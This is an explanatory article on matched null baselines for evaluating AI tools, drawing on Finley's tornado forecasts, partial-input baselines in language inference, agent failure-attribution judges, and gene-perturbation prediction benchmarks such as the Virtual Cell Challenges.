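# Matched null baselines: testing whether an AI tool beats a simple method with the same inputs and outputs

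## What a matched null baseline is

A matched null baseline is a simple method that researchers run beside an AI tool to find out where the tool's score comes from. It takes the same kind of input, gives the same kind of output and is scored the same way, but it lacks whatever supposedly makes the tool valuable. Suppose a program answers questions about X-ray images. Its null might receive only the questions. If the null gets as many answers right, the program's score is no evidence that the images helped.

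Depending on their field, researchers also call a matched null baseline a trivial predictor, uninformative baseline, sanity check, control or null model. The idea is much older than AI, and its best-known case concerns a set of tornado forecasts from 1884.

### Three requirements

The null must have the same interface as the tool, meaning it receives the same inputs and returns the same kind of output, though it may compute that output differently. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test bed in which each prediction task has three operations. "Setup" provides the training data, the test inputs and an example of the required format; "submit" stores the predictions; and "grade" compares them with answers hidden from the method. A large neural network and a rule that always returns the same number can both use this interface.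 The null need not use everything it receives. For example, the programming library scikit-learn includes a ready-made null, *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, that accepts the same commands as a real classifier but ignores the input features.

The null must also use the same test cases and the same metric. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows how much the cases can matter. It studied language-model judges, which read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step or the agent at fault. On one set of 163 failures, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 50.3% of the time, and so was a simple classifier that used only the words of one turn of the log at a time. On the 108 failures caused by errors that the benchmark's makers had injected, the classifier was right 65.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 48.1%. On the 55 failures that arose naturally, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and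 the classifier 20.0%, so a different mix of cases could have put either method ahead.

Finally, the null must lack one ingredient that the researchers can name. This might be part of the input, a stage of training, a mechanism inside the model, the software around it or a person's expertise. If a new tool has both a new technique and a new source of data, and the null has neither, the researchers can't tell which one caused the difference in scores. If the null had the same data, the comparison would test whether the technique adds anything to the score.

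### How it differs from other comparators

Chance level is the score that random guessing would get, and a method without the ingredient can score far higher. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied methods for identifying the step at which an agent's run went wrong. In a run of *n* steps, a random guess is right with probability 1/*n*. On their data, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, without using any information about what happened in the run. A method with 60% accuracy would look good compared with chance but be less accurate than this rule. The rule did well because of how the failures were labeled. In most of the failures they collected themselves, the agent simply gave up, so no single step had put the goal out of reach, and by convention the label went to the point where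 it gave up, near the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures of that kind the last-step rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

An ablation removes one component of the tool to see how far the score falls. This shows whether the tool, as built, depends on that component. A different and much simpler method might reach the same score without it, so Ellington and colleagues ask for ablations and simple baselines as separate comparisons. The two comparisons are the same when the tool still works, with the same inputs and outputs, after the component is removed.

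A human baseline compares the tool with a standard people care about. But people usually use the ingredient too (a radiologist looks at the X-ray), so the comparison doesn't show whether the tool's score depends on it. Comparison with the best existing system has a similar limit, because it ranks two tools that may both have the ingredient or both rely on the same shortcut.

### The main kinds

The simplest null is a trivial predictor, which returns a constant, such as the most common class in the training data, or follows a fixed rule that isn't fitted to individual cases. A strong simple baseline is a carefully fitted simple model, such as a linear regression, used to find out whether a complex model was necessary. A partial-input baseline is a model that attempts the full task with part of the input withheld, like the program that gets the questions without the X-rays. A shuffled-input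 null is the tool itself, run on inputs that have been swapped between cases so that they carry no relevant information.

If a model's value is supposed to come from what it has learned, researchers can replace some of its learned values with random ones and score the result. For an AI agent, the null may be the same language model without its scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model act. In studies with people, the null can be a sham condition, in which participants believe they have AI help but get none.

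These nulls differ greatly in how much they remove from the tool being tested. A trivial predictor ignores the individual case, so beating it shows only that something about the case was informative. Ellington and colleagues define this low bar as the worst performance that any predictive model should achieve. A claim about the images, the training or the scaffold needs a null that removes only that component and keeps everything else the same.

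### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 Sergeant John P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began an experimental programme of tornado forecasts. Twice a day, working from surface weather maps, Finley classed each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results for March, April and May. Of 2,803 forecasts, 28 were hits (Finley forecast a tornado and one occurred), 72 were false alarms, 23 were misses and 2,680 were correct forecasts of "no tornado". Finley's measure of success was the share of correct forecasts, now usually called accuracy:

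(28 + 2,680) / 2,803 = 96.6%

Two months after Finley published, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal. Tornadoes had occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on the other 2,752, an accuracy of 98.2%. Gilbert wrote that one could match or beat Finley "without any study of the meteorological record" (transcribed in Halbert 2021, *Library Series*).

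Gilbert's rule covers the same districts and periods as Finley's forecasts and is scored with Finley's metric, but it doesn't use the weather map and always gives the same one of Finley's two possible answers. It was still more accurate than Finley, an expert, which also shows the problem with human baselines. Gilbert thought the forecasts showed progress, but saw a fallacy in counting forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult.

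### The normalised score

A normalised score puts the tool, the null and some chosen reference on one scale:

normalised score = (tool − null) / (reference − null)

A tool that only equals the null gets 0, one that equals the reference gets 1, and one that does worse than the null gets a negative number. Meteorologists use the name skill score for this quantity, and their reference site *Forecast verification* takes a perfect score as the reference. Ellington and colleagues instead use the score of a published deep learning model, because they want to know how much of that model's advantage a simpler one can recover. With perfection as the reference and "no tornado" as the null, Finley's accuracy becomes

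(0.9661 − 0.9818) / (1 − 0.9818) ≈ −0.86

Counting mistakes gives the same result. The constant rule made 51 and Finley made 95, which is 44 more, and −44/51 is −0.86.

The rescaling makes the most difference when the null already does well. A blog post, *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance*, compares two hypothetical classifiers with error rates of 2% and 1%. If the baseline's error rate is 50%, their normalised scores are 0.96 and 0.98, both excellent. If the baseline's error rate is only 2.5%, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6.

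In this formula, the reference has to lie above the null, or the sign of the result loses its meaning. The result can also be unstable in small samples, as *Forecast verification* warns, and Finley's denominator rests on just 51 tornadoes. It helps to test both ends of the scale. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse biological images, an empty output folder gets an outcome score of zero on every task. The correct answers, submitted as a positive control (a comparator known to be good), score about 1 on every task that has a file of correct answers.

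A different null changes Finley's result. In *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Stephenson (2000) works out how random forecasts would have done with the same number of tornado warnings as Finley's. About 2 of the 100 warnings would have been hits, against Finley's 28. Such forecasts would be about 94.7% accurate, which gives Finley a normalised score of about +0.36 against this null. This null amounts to shuffling Finley's forecasts between occasions, which keeps the number of warnings but removes their connection with the weather. It is therefore the closer match for the claim that Finley's study of the maps helped to pick out the dangerous occasions, and Stephenson concludes that the forecasts did have some real skill. The constant rule tests whether a forecaster who wants high accuracy should issue warnings at all, and a forecaster with Finley's rate of false alarms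 should not.

### The metric matters too

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived that +0.36 in 1888 but thought little of it, because Finley's percentage mixed easy and hard forecasts. Murphy reports that Doolittle wrote that taking chance out of such a mixture "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The objection applies to normalised scores in general, because rescaling a metric does not help if it rewards the wrong thing.

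Gilbert had already proposed a metric that leaves out correct forecasts of "no tornado". Now known to meteorologists as the threat score, it divides the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed. Finley's forecasts score 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 28/123, or 23%. The rule that always forecasts "no tornado" scores zero because it has no hits. Finley's forecasts therefore beat this null on the threat score, although they lost to it on accuracy.

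Which null scores best depends on the metric. The hit rate, the share of actual tornadoes that Finley had forecast, does not count false alarms, so a rule that always forecasts a tornado gets a perfect score. In 1884 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate (the share of tornado-free occasions with a warning) from the hit rate. Always forecasting a tornado and never forecasting one both score zero on that measure.

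| Metric | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Always "tornado" | Random warnings at Finley's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Threat score | 22.8% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Hit rate | 54.9% | 0% | 100% | 3.6% |
| Peirce's measure | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same thing happens with current AI systems. In another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, the judge must identify the set of faulty agents in a conversation between several agents. A rule that labels every agent faulty scored 49.2% on micro-F1, a metric that gives partial credit to a set containing both faulty and non-faulty agents. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, which is not meaningfully different. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct sets, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A researcher who reported only micro-F1 would have concluded that GPT-4.1 did no better than the rule.

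### What follows from a tie

If a null matches the tool's score, a method can reach that score without the ingredient, so the test gives no reason to credit the ingredient. The tool may still use the ingredient, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Models that saw only the hypothesis did surprisingly well, and many researchers inferred that models with both sentences were ignoring the premise too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On one standard dataset, their hypothesis-only model was right 70% of the time, against 91% for the model with both sentences. They then took examples that a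 simple model had answered correctly from part of the input, and rewrote the rest, the context, so that the right answer changed. A model that ignored the context would have given the same answer as before. Over 600 such examples, covering two related tasks, the full model gave the new correct answer at least 75% of the time in seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% of the time in the eighth. However, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covered more tasks and datasets, found that full models may still rely on shortcuts in part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

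A tool that ties with the baseline is sometimes relying on the same shortcut. Xu and Gao also examined logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's makers had inserted one error into each log. In 310 of the 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step, so a rule that names the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Judges that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% to 100%. Xu and Gao then filled the blank steps after the error with plausible reasoning about the task. Across two training runs, the smaller of the two trained models lost 98 and 99 percentage points, and the larger lost 36 and 31. Judges without this training lost at most 9. These results showed that the trained judges had depended on where the reasoning stopped. Their tie with the rule was not enough to show this, because careful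 checking could have produced the same scores.

A null that does badly calls for similar caution. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset in which each hypothesis appears three times, each time with a different correct label, and the premise is simply the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, while a model that sees both parts can get everything right by copying the premise. Real data contain subtler shortcuts of this kind. On the standard dataset that Srikanth and Rudinger later used, a hypothesis-only model got 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, and the new model solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one of them, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy was crying. The model correctly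 answered that the premise contradicted the hypothesis, though no person could work that out from the noun and the hypothesis alone.

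## Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Biologists find out what a gene does by switching it on or off in living cells and measuring how the activity of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, and the same change can have different effects in different cell types. No laboratory can test every combination, so several research groups have trained AI models to predict the results. In 2025, a comparison suggested that these models offered little improvement over very simple nulls. Since then, researchers have mostly argued about which metrics can detect a good prediction.

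### What researchers expected of the models

The standard experiment, Perturb-seq, uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of chosen genes, with a different perturbation in each group of cells. Researchers then count the RNA molecules in each cell. Cells make RNA copies of the genes they are using, so the counts show how active each gene is (its expression). Counts from a single cell are noisy and mostly zeros, so researchers usually average over all the cells that had the same perturbation. This gives one list per perturbation, with a number for each gene, and a similar list for unperturbed control cells.

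A model for this task receives the control expression and the name of the gene or genes to perturb. It must return the expression of thousands of genes after the perturbation.

Many of the models are foundation models, large neural networks that developers first train on general data and then adapt to particular tasks. scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer learned from the RNA counts of millions of unperturbed cells. Their developers hoped to repeat the success of language models. A network that learns which genes rise and fall together might also learn how genes regulate one another, and so predict what happens when one of them changes. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes Geneformer's developers as writing that it had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics", and scGPT's as writing that it "effectively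 distills critical biological insights". Another model, GEARS, takes its background knowledge from the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do, and uses it to relate genes that have not been perturbed to genes that have.

### Pairs of genes

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. They began with data from an earlier team, which had switched on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line. The models trained on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits. They measured error as the Euclidean distance between the predicted and measured expression of the 1,000 most active genes.

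There were two nulls:

no change: prediction = control

additive: prediction = A + B − control

Here A and B are the measured expression after perturbing each gene alone. Suppose a third gene has an expression of 5 in control cells, 6 after the first perturbation and 7 after the second. The additive null predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 for the pair. It subtracts the control value once because A and B both include it. Expression is on a logarithmic scale, so adding changes means multiplying RNA counts. Neither null uses the training pairs. The additive null also cannot represent an interaction, meaning a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate ones, and interactions are the main reason for studying pairs.

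Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive null. The result was the same when the team used a correlation instead of a distance, or scored other sets of genes, including those that changed the most.

A model could have a large overall error and still be good at spotting interactions, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested that separately. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, they found 5,035 interactions, where expression differed from the additive prediction by more than noise would explain. They then ranked each model's predictions by how far they were from the additive one. The additive null can't be tested this way because it never predicts an interaction. The "no change" baseline can be, because its prediction is far from the additive one whenever the summed effect of the two perturbations is large. None of the models found interactions better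 than "no change" did.

The models mostly predicted interactions in which the joint effect is smaller than the sum. They seldom predicted a joint effect larger than the sum, and were rarely right when they did. This was partly because their output hardly depended on the input. For most genes, scGPT and two of the other foundation models predicted the same expression whatever the perturbation. GEARS and scFoundation did change their predictions from one perturbation to the next, but by much less than the measured expression changed.

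### Genes nobody has perturbed

The additive null needs measurements of both single perturbations, so it cannot predict the effect of a gene that is missing from the training data. For this harder task, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three other datasets, in K562 cells and in a line of retinal cells called RPE1, and two other nulls. The simpler one predicts the average expression over all the training perturbations, whatever the new gene is. The other is a linear model:

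Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y is the table of measurements, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. The vector b holds the average of each row, so b alone is the training mean. The rest of the formula predicts how each perturbation differs from that mean. G holds ten numbers describing each measured gene, P holds ten describing each perturbed gene, and W is a ten-by-ten table of weights for combining the two descriptions.

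To obtain G, the team compressed the training table with principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many columns in a few. Genes that responded alike across the training perturbations get similar rows in G. For P, the team reused the rows of G that belong to the perturbed genes. To predict the effect of a new perturbation, the model takes the target gene's row in G, multiplies it by W and adds b. This assumes that how a gene responds when other genes change helps predict what happens when the gene itself changes. A single matrix formula gives the best W, without lengthy training.

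None of the deep learning models consistently beat either the mean or the linear model.

The linear model can also take a G or P from other sources. The team gave it the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned in pretraining, and the perturbation descriptions from GEARS. With these, the linear model predicted at least as well as scGPT and GEARS did with their own prediction machinery. The descriptions from scGPT and scFoundation also helped it outperform the mean, so pretraining had captured something relevant. But these descriptions did not consistently improve on ones computed from the training data alone.

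One version of the linear model consistently beat everything else. It took P from perturbation experiments in the other cell line, so results in K562 cells helped to predict RPE1 cells and vice versa. For this task, measurements of a few thousand perturbations were more useful than measurements of millions of unperturbed cells. The result does not show that linear models are better than neural networks, because the deep models lacked this perturbation data.

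To help keep the comparison fair, the team asked the models' original developers to review its code. When CPA's developers sent a correction that made their model perform worse, the team kept the better result. However, the study covers only four datasets. It also uses K562, a cancer cell line, and Geneformer's developers had excluded such lines from the model's training data because they have many mutations.

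### Why earlier papers had not seen this

The papers that introduced GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation included comparisons against GEARS, CPA and a linear model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think that some of these methods were too easy to beat. CPA's developers did not design it to predict the effects of unseen perturbations. The linear model in the scGPT paper appears to have predicted "no change" whenever the perturbation was new.

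### Why squared error favours the mean

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting the average does so well partly because most perturbations do not affect most genes.

In an invented example, a perturbation raises two of a cell's 100 genes 2 units above their average across all perturbations, while the other 98 stay at their average. The mean null is exactly right for the 98 genes and off by 2 for each of the other two, so its mean squared error is (2 × 2²) / 100 = 0.08. A program whose 100 predictions are each off by 0.3 has a mean squared error of (100 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.09. The program scores worse than the null even if its predictions correctly identify both affected genes, which is what the biologist wanted to know, and the null contains no information about this perturbation.

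Mejia and colleagues propose giving each gene a weight:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ (measuredᵢ − predictedᵢ)²

The weights add up to 1. They are large for genes whose expression under this perturbation differs clearly from their expression under all the other perturbations. In the example, suppose each affected gene has a weight of 0.4 and the other 98 share the remaining 0.2.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Weighted error |
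|---|---|---|
| Average of all perturbations | 0.08 | 3.2 |
| Both affected genes found, every value off by 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Low error and useful prediction also diverge in real data. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. Correlations between predicted and measured expression exceeded 0.95 on most datasets and hardly differed between methods. They were highest where the perturbation had barely changed the cell. When the comparison used changes from control instead, perturbations with large effects scored better. In *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replacing randomly chosen test genes with ones less like the training genes lowered the average squared error by about 10%. But there was 23% less overlap between the 50 genes predicted to change most and the 50 that actually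 did.

Researchers had tried to avoid this problem by scoring the change from control, usually as the correlation across genes between the predicted and measured changes. This metric has a different weakness, because perturbed cells often differ from control cells in ways that have little to do with which gene was perturbed. If every perturbation causes the same general shift, the average of all perturbations contains that shift and correlates well with each of them. In 10,000 simulated datasets, Mejia and colleagues found that the mean null's score on this metric rose with the size of the systematic difference between control and perturbed cells (a correlation of 0.54) and fell with the number of control cells (−0.48). They recommend measuring changes from the average of all perturbed cells, which removes the shared shift.

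### Testing the metric with a positive control

A metric needs to be tested before it is used to judge a model. Mejia and colleagues did this with what they call a technical duplicate: they randomly split the cells that had received one perturbation into two halves and used the average of one half to predict the other. This is like predicting an experiment's result by repeating it, which is about as good as a model's prediction could be, so the duplicate serves as a positive control. If a metric scores the duplicate no higher than the mean, even an excellent model would tie with the mean on that metric, and the tie would give no information about the model. The program in the invented example could be such a duplicate, with measurement noise of 0.3 on every gene.

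Miller and colleagues extended this into a direct reply to the critical studies in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (October 2025). They tested the calibration of 13 metrics on 14 perturbation datasets by comparing negative controls with positive ones, including a new positive control called the interpolated duplicate. They summarised each metric's calibration as a number called the dynamic range fraction. Mean squared error and the correlation of changes from control were often poorly calibrated. Weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently well calibrated, and on these the deep learning models beat the mean, "no change" and linear nulls. In some cases they also beat the additive null on pairs of genes. Miller and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of failure were largely due to poorly calibrated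 metrics.

This is a strong reply, because the two metrics it criticizes are the main ones that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used, and a poorly calibrated metric can't support the conclusion that a model has learned nothing. Some of the replacement metrics give the mean a score of zero or less by construction, so beating the mean on them is weak evidence. Beating the linear model is more informative, because the linear model also makes a different prediction for each perturbed gene. On pairs, the additive null remains competitive in many cases. The original result for pairs also held for the genes that had changed most, so it did not depend on counting unaffected genes.

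However, the weighted error barely penalizes false alarms, much like the hit rate in Finley's tornado forecasts. If the program in the example were wrong by a full unit on each of the 98 unaffected genes, its weighted error would rise only from 0.09 to 0.27, still far below the mean's 3.2. A biologist who trusted the program would then investigate 98 genes that had not changed. The weights are also calculated from the measured response, so they aren't available to someone using the model to choose an experiment.

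### Shared shifts in the data

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, reached a similar diagnosis of the metrics but were less optimistic about the models. They tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets against two nulls. The perturbed mean is the average over all perturbed training cells. The matching mean, for a pair of genes, is the average of the two single-gene results, with the perturbed mean standing in for any gene missing from the training data:

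matching mean = (A + B) / 2

With the earlier numbers of 6 and 7, the matching mean predicts 6.5, while the additive null predicts 8. Relative to the control value of 5, the matching mean always predicts half the change that the additive null does. Correlation ignores the overall size of the changes, so the two nulls get identical correlation scores when both single results are available, although their squared errors differ.

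On all ten datasets, the perturbed mean correlated more strongly with the measured changes from single-gene perturbations than any of the three models did. When the team scored only the 20 genes that had changed most, the perturbed mean did better than the models or about as well on all but three datasets, which came from one source and on which scGPT did best. For unseen pairs of genes, the matching mean beat the best model, GEARS, by 11%.

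The team looked for the shared shift that would explain these scores. In the RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in the G1 phase of the cell cycle, against 25% of control cells. Many different perturbations damage the chromosomes of these cells, and the cells stop dividing in response. A model can therefore predict part of the result of almost any perturbation in RPE1 by predicting the signs of a halted cell cycle. In two other popular datasets, the perturbations had similar effects because the original researchers had chosen genes from a few related processes. The shared shift was notably weaker in the three datasets on which scGPT won.

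When Viñas Torné and colleagues scored only the effects specific to each perturbation, unseen perturbations were much harder to predict than the standard metrics suggest. Some methods could partly recover the effects of groups of genes with related functions. These findings are compatible with Miller and colleagues' result, because a model can beat the nulls on a well-calibrated metric and still be far from accurate.

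The choice of data also affects how well nulls perform on simpler versions of the task, in which a model predicts only whether a gene changes, or in which direction. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a majority vote, which gives each measured gene its most common answer in the training data and ignores which gene was perturbed. It was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks but did far worse on the full, unfiltered data. On the unfiltered data, a classifier that copied the answers of the most similar known cases matched methods built on large language models.

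### Easy and hard perturbations

*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, suggests why average scores have given such different impressions. For each perturbation, it calculates "baseline saturation", the share of the range between the negative and positive controls that a matched simple baseline covers. This is in effect the baseline's normalised score for that perturbation.

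Across nine datasets and six kinds of test, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations. About 30% were resistant, meaning that the baselines left a reproducible effect unexplained. The deep learning models scGPT, GEARS and PRESAGE beat the baselines specifically on the resistant perturbations. They identified which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much. Most cases in a typical test set are easy, so averaging over the whole set hides this gain.

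Perturbations were resistant mainly when their effects were unlike the dataset average, and the same gene could be easy in one type of cell and resistant in another. This supports the case for the deep models on the perturbations that biologists would most like to predict. However, selecting the cases where a baseline failed favours any second method whose errors fall elsewhere. Selecting the cases where the deep models failed would likewise favour the baseline. Choosing the hard cases from separate data would avoid this bias.

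### The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025

The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, tried to settle such questions with a public contest. For the first Virtual Cell Challenge it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells under 300 perturbations. As BiopharmaTrend reported when the contest opened, teams received the results for 150 of the genes, while 50 others served for a live leaderboard and 100 for the final test. The organisers scored every entry relative to a baseline of averages from the training set. There were three metrics:

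- The differential expression score measured whether a model identified the right set of changed genes.
- The perturbation discrimination score measured whether each prediction was closer to its own experiment than to the others.
- The mean absolute error measured the accuracy of the expression values across all genes.

Almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. The scoring did not penalise results worse than the baseline, so a team that could not beat it could ignore this metric. The leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics.

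Those scores could be gamed too. One team showed that the discrimination score rises when a model exaggerates all its predicted changes. The team that came third chose a scaling factor for this purpose. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by the participant claudiachu99, describes a way to exploit the differential expression score with a constant prediction. Entries included control cells as well as predictions, so a participant could set the control values close to zero and submit the ordinary control average as the prediction for every perturbation. The most active genes then appeared to have changed the most, although the submission contained no information about any perturbation. Running constant outputs through the scoring software before the contest, with the control cells editable as they were for participants, could have exposed the problem.

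The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a foundation model with statistics from the training set, such as how often each gene changes. The team reported that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics. The drug-discovery company Turbine entered a regression model of a type first described in 1970. *How did we get a regression model to the top* (Turbine, 2025) reports that the model led the table for a while and finished 15th.

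During the contest, the Arc Institute added a Generalist Prize for the best average rank on seven metrics among the highest-scoring entries. It went to a team from Altos Labs, whose generative model had not made the top three. The ranking compared the teams only with each other, not with a null baseline.

### Copying from other cells in 2026

The second contest, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), had a different task, which was to predict the effects of turning genes down in six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final ranking. For these cell lines, teams had only data on the unperturbed cells and a list of genes. There was no official training set, and teams could use any other data they liked. The final ranking combined six metrics, because a narrow set had encouraged teams to optimise for the scoring.

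DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了,前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese-language report, gives the results of the Arc virtual cell competition. Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263. Illumina (2026) credited its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of perturbation measurements. FlowState cleaned and combined 222 public datasets and used no pretrained foundation model.

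The top five teams all started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell line. Public data from K562 cells alone included such measurements for 277 of the 300 test genes. Xaira had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but its team blended the model's predictions with existing measurements and corrected them statistically. The same kind of data had given the linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues its advantage.

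The closest null for this task is therefore a straight copy, which takes the response from one cell line and submits it for another. It lacks the ability to adapt a response to a new kind of cell, which the contest set out to test. DeepTech reports an Arc Institute analysis showing that the leading models are still close to copying. For the same perturbed gene, the measured responses in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.55, while the responses predicted by the ten best models on the leaderboard data had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Submitting one copied response for every cell line would give a similarity of 1. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said at the award ceremony that models do not yet add much information beyond a direct measurement from another cell line.

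The leading models also produced many false positives. A perturbation in the leaderboard data typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500, and Xaira's about 122 to 136. The entries as a whole did markedly worse on the test cell line in which perturbations changed the most genes.

### A model built on top of the null

On December 1, 2026, Google DeepMind and academic partners published CellGemma, a language model that does beat the mean over a broad range of tests. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than 564 million single-cell profiles, as they report in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. The model learns to predict how each response deviates from the population average, so the tool now includes the average response, which is the null in most of these studies. Training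 therefore does not reward the model for reproducing what all perturbations have in common.

Across 32 test settings covering drugs, genes, immune signals and clinical treatments, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal. The population mean recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%. On a scale where the population mean scores 0 and the full achievable signal scores 1, CellGemma scores (49 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 0.24, and the earlier model scores slightly below 0. The gain could come from the training target or from the amount of data.

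Wang and colleagues also used the model to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can recognise and attack. In the laboratory, some of the chosen compounds raised GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. The compounds had not appeared in the training or evaluation data, so the model could not have memorised their effects. To tell whether the model improved the choice, one would also want the success rate of an equally long list chosen by a simpler rule, such as picking the compounds with the largest average effect on GPNMB in other cells.

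## Simple models built for thirty-six published studies

Specialists built the null baselines for gene perturbation by hand, one problem at a time. In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues tried to automate this work. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers presenting deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, and had an AI agent build a simple model for each task. The median simple model recovered 95.5% of the published method's lead over a trivial predictor. On 12 tasks, the simple model matched or beat the published method.

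### Earlier re-tests

Researchers in other fields had already found that simple methods could match complex ones. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) re-examined 18 papers that used neural networks to recommend items to users. It reproduced seven of the methods and found that simpler ones could often outperform six of them. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that, on nine datasets, one-layer linear models did better than Transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

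Later re-tests of recommenders have mostly had similar results. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) covered five neural models that try to infer what a user is looking for, and none beat well-tuned non-neural methods. In *Eval4DiRec*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a re-test by Benigni and colleagues of nine recommenders based on diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. Benigni's team fully reproduced only a minority of the original results, and well-tuned simpler methods often did better. Wang and colleagues ran 14 diffusion recommenders under the same conditions and still see strong potential in the technique.

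Forecasting has changed more, because developers now pretrain large networks on huge collections of time series. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested one of these networks, Google's TimesFM-3, on 7,200 artificial series that could not have been in its training data. Neither it nor the classical statistical methods won overall. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for each kind of series, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error on some kind. The classical methods' worst failures were on series with only two seasonal cycles to learn from. With four or more cycles, an automatically fitted classical model was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal data that matched the classical model's assumptions. A re-test can therefore go out of date when a new generation of models arrives, which is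 one reason to want an easy way to repeat it.

### Choosing the tasks

Ellington and colleagues drew on open-access papers published between January 2024 and September 2026. A language model screened the abstracts for deep learning methods, then searched the full texts for prediction tasks with known answers. The selection rules called for the one task per paper that best represented its central contribution, even if another would have been easier to set up. The researchers checked that the tasks and papers were appropriate, and baseline results did not influence the choice. The tasks include predicting how well organic molecules dissolve, where a protein binds small molecules, and, from neural recordings, how much force a finger exerts.

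The team used the first complete set that covered eight scientific fields with at least three tasks in each. The set is not a random sample of the literature. Half of the papers appeared in *Nature Communications*, and one each in *Science*, *Cell* and *Cell Systems*. All 36 papers had public data, and such papers may differ from the rest of the literature.

### What the agent could use

The agent was Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, with tools for handling files and running a script. It made five independent attempts at each task. In each attempt, it received the data through the test bed's "setup" operation, read a description of the task, wrote one script and ran it once. The script had to train a model, estimate its accuracy on training cases it had set aside, and write a prediction for every test case. The researchers kept the test answers outside the agent's computing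 environment and graded the predictions there.

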